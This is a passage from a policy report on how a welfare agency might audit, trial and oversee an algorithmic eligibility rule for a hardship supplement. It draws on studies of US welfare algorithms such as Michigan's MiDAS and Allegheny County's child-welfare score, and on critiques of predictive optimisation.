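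An end date forces the agency to repeat the tests even if nobody complains. In Barcelona, the gap between the shares of men and women shortlisted shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented change to the software. The overall shortlisting rate halved in the same period, so the process may not have become fairer, but an audit of either year would not have accurately described the other. For the hardship supplement, renewal after three years should require a new random check sample and a new distributional check. The agency must also keep enough experienced caseworkers to decide applications without the rule, or nobody will be able to stop using it in practice.

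### When human oversight holds

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) compares six state and county systems, including Michigan's MiDAS, a New York fraud detector and a Los Angeles County programme that predicts who may become homeless. Dedyaev used 52 documents to rate each system at two or three points in time on six features, such as the quality of appeals and who bears the consequences of errors.

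Dedyaev concludes that the last of these matters most. In Los Angeles, a wrong prediction may give someone help they didn't need, while in Michigan it led to a demand for money. Five conditions seemed to stop a system from becoming more punitive:

- The state bears the cost of errors.
- A person makes the decision with the prediction as one input, and does not merely review a decision the system has made.
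- No law ties a person's entitlement to the system's output.
- Outsiders evaluate the system continuously.
- A statute commits the programme to helping people.

Oversight of this kind lasted in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a model scores reports of child neglect and abuse. Published figures show how often staff there override its recommendations. But families still could not appeal the score, and none of the six features changed during nine years of outside evaluations and criticism, so the conditions can keep a bad arrangement stable as well as a good one.

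The comparison suggests what to try but can't prove that it works. Dedyaev did the rating alone, and the results of the Los Angeles trial are still unpublished. The Los Angeles programme also had no penalties to impose, so its restraint may come from its purpose. Dedyaev counts nine years to reverse MiDAS, but Michigan stopped making fully automated fraud findings in less than two, and litigation took up much of the remaining time.

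The hardship agency could apply the first two conditions by having caseworkers record their own view before they see the prediction, and by continuing existing payments until caseworkers have resolved any doubts. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn that hearing officers often defer to an algorithm, or cannot reach a different decision because it has replaced the other criteria. The agency should therefore keep the old written guidance in force for appeals.

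### What changes for a risk score or a tax schedule

| Stage | Risk score | Learned tax schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Legal audit | Check that a flag alone cannot stop a payment or create a debt | Check that the legislature itself will set the rates |
| Random check sample | Measure wrongful flags and missed errors | Retrain with many random seeds, since no tax rate has a correct answer on file |
| Distributional check | Compare wrongful flags across groups and incomes | Use microsimulation to find who gains and who loses |
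| Shadow run | Score live claims without acting on the scores | Calculate bills under both schedules but collect only the existing tax |
| Staged rollout | Mix flagged and random cases without telling investigators which are which | Try it on people only with the legislature's consent and compensation for those who pay more |
| Full use | Keep checking random cases and retire the score if it loses its advantage | Fix the rates for a set period and require a vote to change them |

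The trial of a risk score can be much smaller if the score works well. An agency could detect an advantage as large as the one Rotterdam reported with about 270 checks in each group. A shadow run of a tax schedule would reveal software errors and unexpected bills, but not how people respond to the new rates, because they would still be paying the old ones.

### Delay and paperwork

Testing takes time, and eligible people may go unpaid in the meantime. If the rule would cut the exclusion error from 10% to 8%, each year of delay means 2,400 more wrongful refusals. But if it would raise the error to 17.5%, launching it would add 9,000 a year. If these are the only possibilities, an immediate launch does more harm than a year's delay when the chance that the rule raises the error is above 2,400 / (2,400 + 9,000), or 21%. The agency has no good way of knowing that chance before testing.

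The agency can reduce the harm from delay by using the rule only for approvals at first. When the rule predicts that someone is eligible, the agency pays at once, and caseworkers decide the other applications as before. Eligible people then have two chances of approval instead of one. The government would probably also pay more ineligible people, but it would bear the cost of those mistakes itself.

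Even good checks can become a formality. New York City requires employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias every year. Galdón-Clavell cites a study of 391 employers in which only 5% had posted an audit, and 96% of the posted audits reported passing results. Published figures can also be impossible to verify. According to Dedyaev, New York State's labour department claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in fraud but could not document the figure for state auditors. The hardship agency should therefore give the audit office the underlying cases to recheck, and the rule should expire automatically if the agency misses a test.

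### Decisions that should not rest on prediction

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that some systems should not get even this far without a special justification. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict a person's future and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They make seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
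- The recorded outcome may differ from what officials care about.
- The people in the training data may differ from those the system judges.
- Human lives are hard to predict by any method.
- Technical corrections cannot remove the causes of unequal results.
- Proper explanations and appeals use up much of the promised saving.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

"Against Predictive Optimization" examines eight systems that predict outcomes such as rearrest, school dropout and performance at work, and reports at least partial evidence for all seven of its objections in each one. It therefore treats any such system as illegitimate until the developer answers all seven. However, the eight systems are not a random sample, none is used to decide who is eligible for a benefit, and much of the evidence is circumstantial. There is still a strong case for putting the burden of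 proof on the developer, who has data that the applicant lacks.

The hardship rule is outside their definition because it predicts whether someone is below the income and savings limit now. If ministers instead gave the supplement to people likely to fall into rent arrears within six months, the definition would apply. Appeals would also become much harder, because an applicant can prove last month's income with a payslip but can't prove whether they will fall into arrears. Even perfect predictions of arrears would not show whether the supplement prevents them better than debt advice would. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses this gap between predicting an outcome and changing it.

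If there were money for only half of the eligible people, Wang and colleagues would consider a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or priority for published categories such as families with young children. A lottery can pass over the person in the greatest need, and well-organised groups can lobby for a favourable category. But people can understand either method, and neither requires officials to claim to know an applicant's future.

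Wang and colleagues also cite research in which simple formulas that a person can work out by hand were about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. The hardship agency should test such a formula on the same 8,500 applications. If it does as well as the learned rule, the agency should use it, because applicants could check the result themselves.
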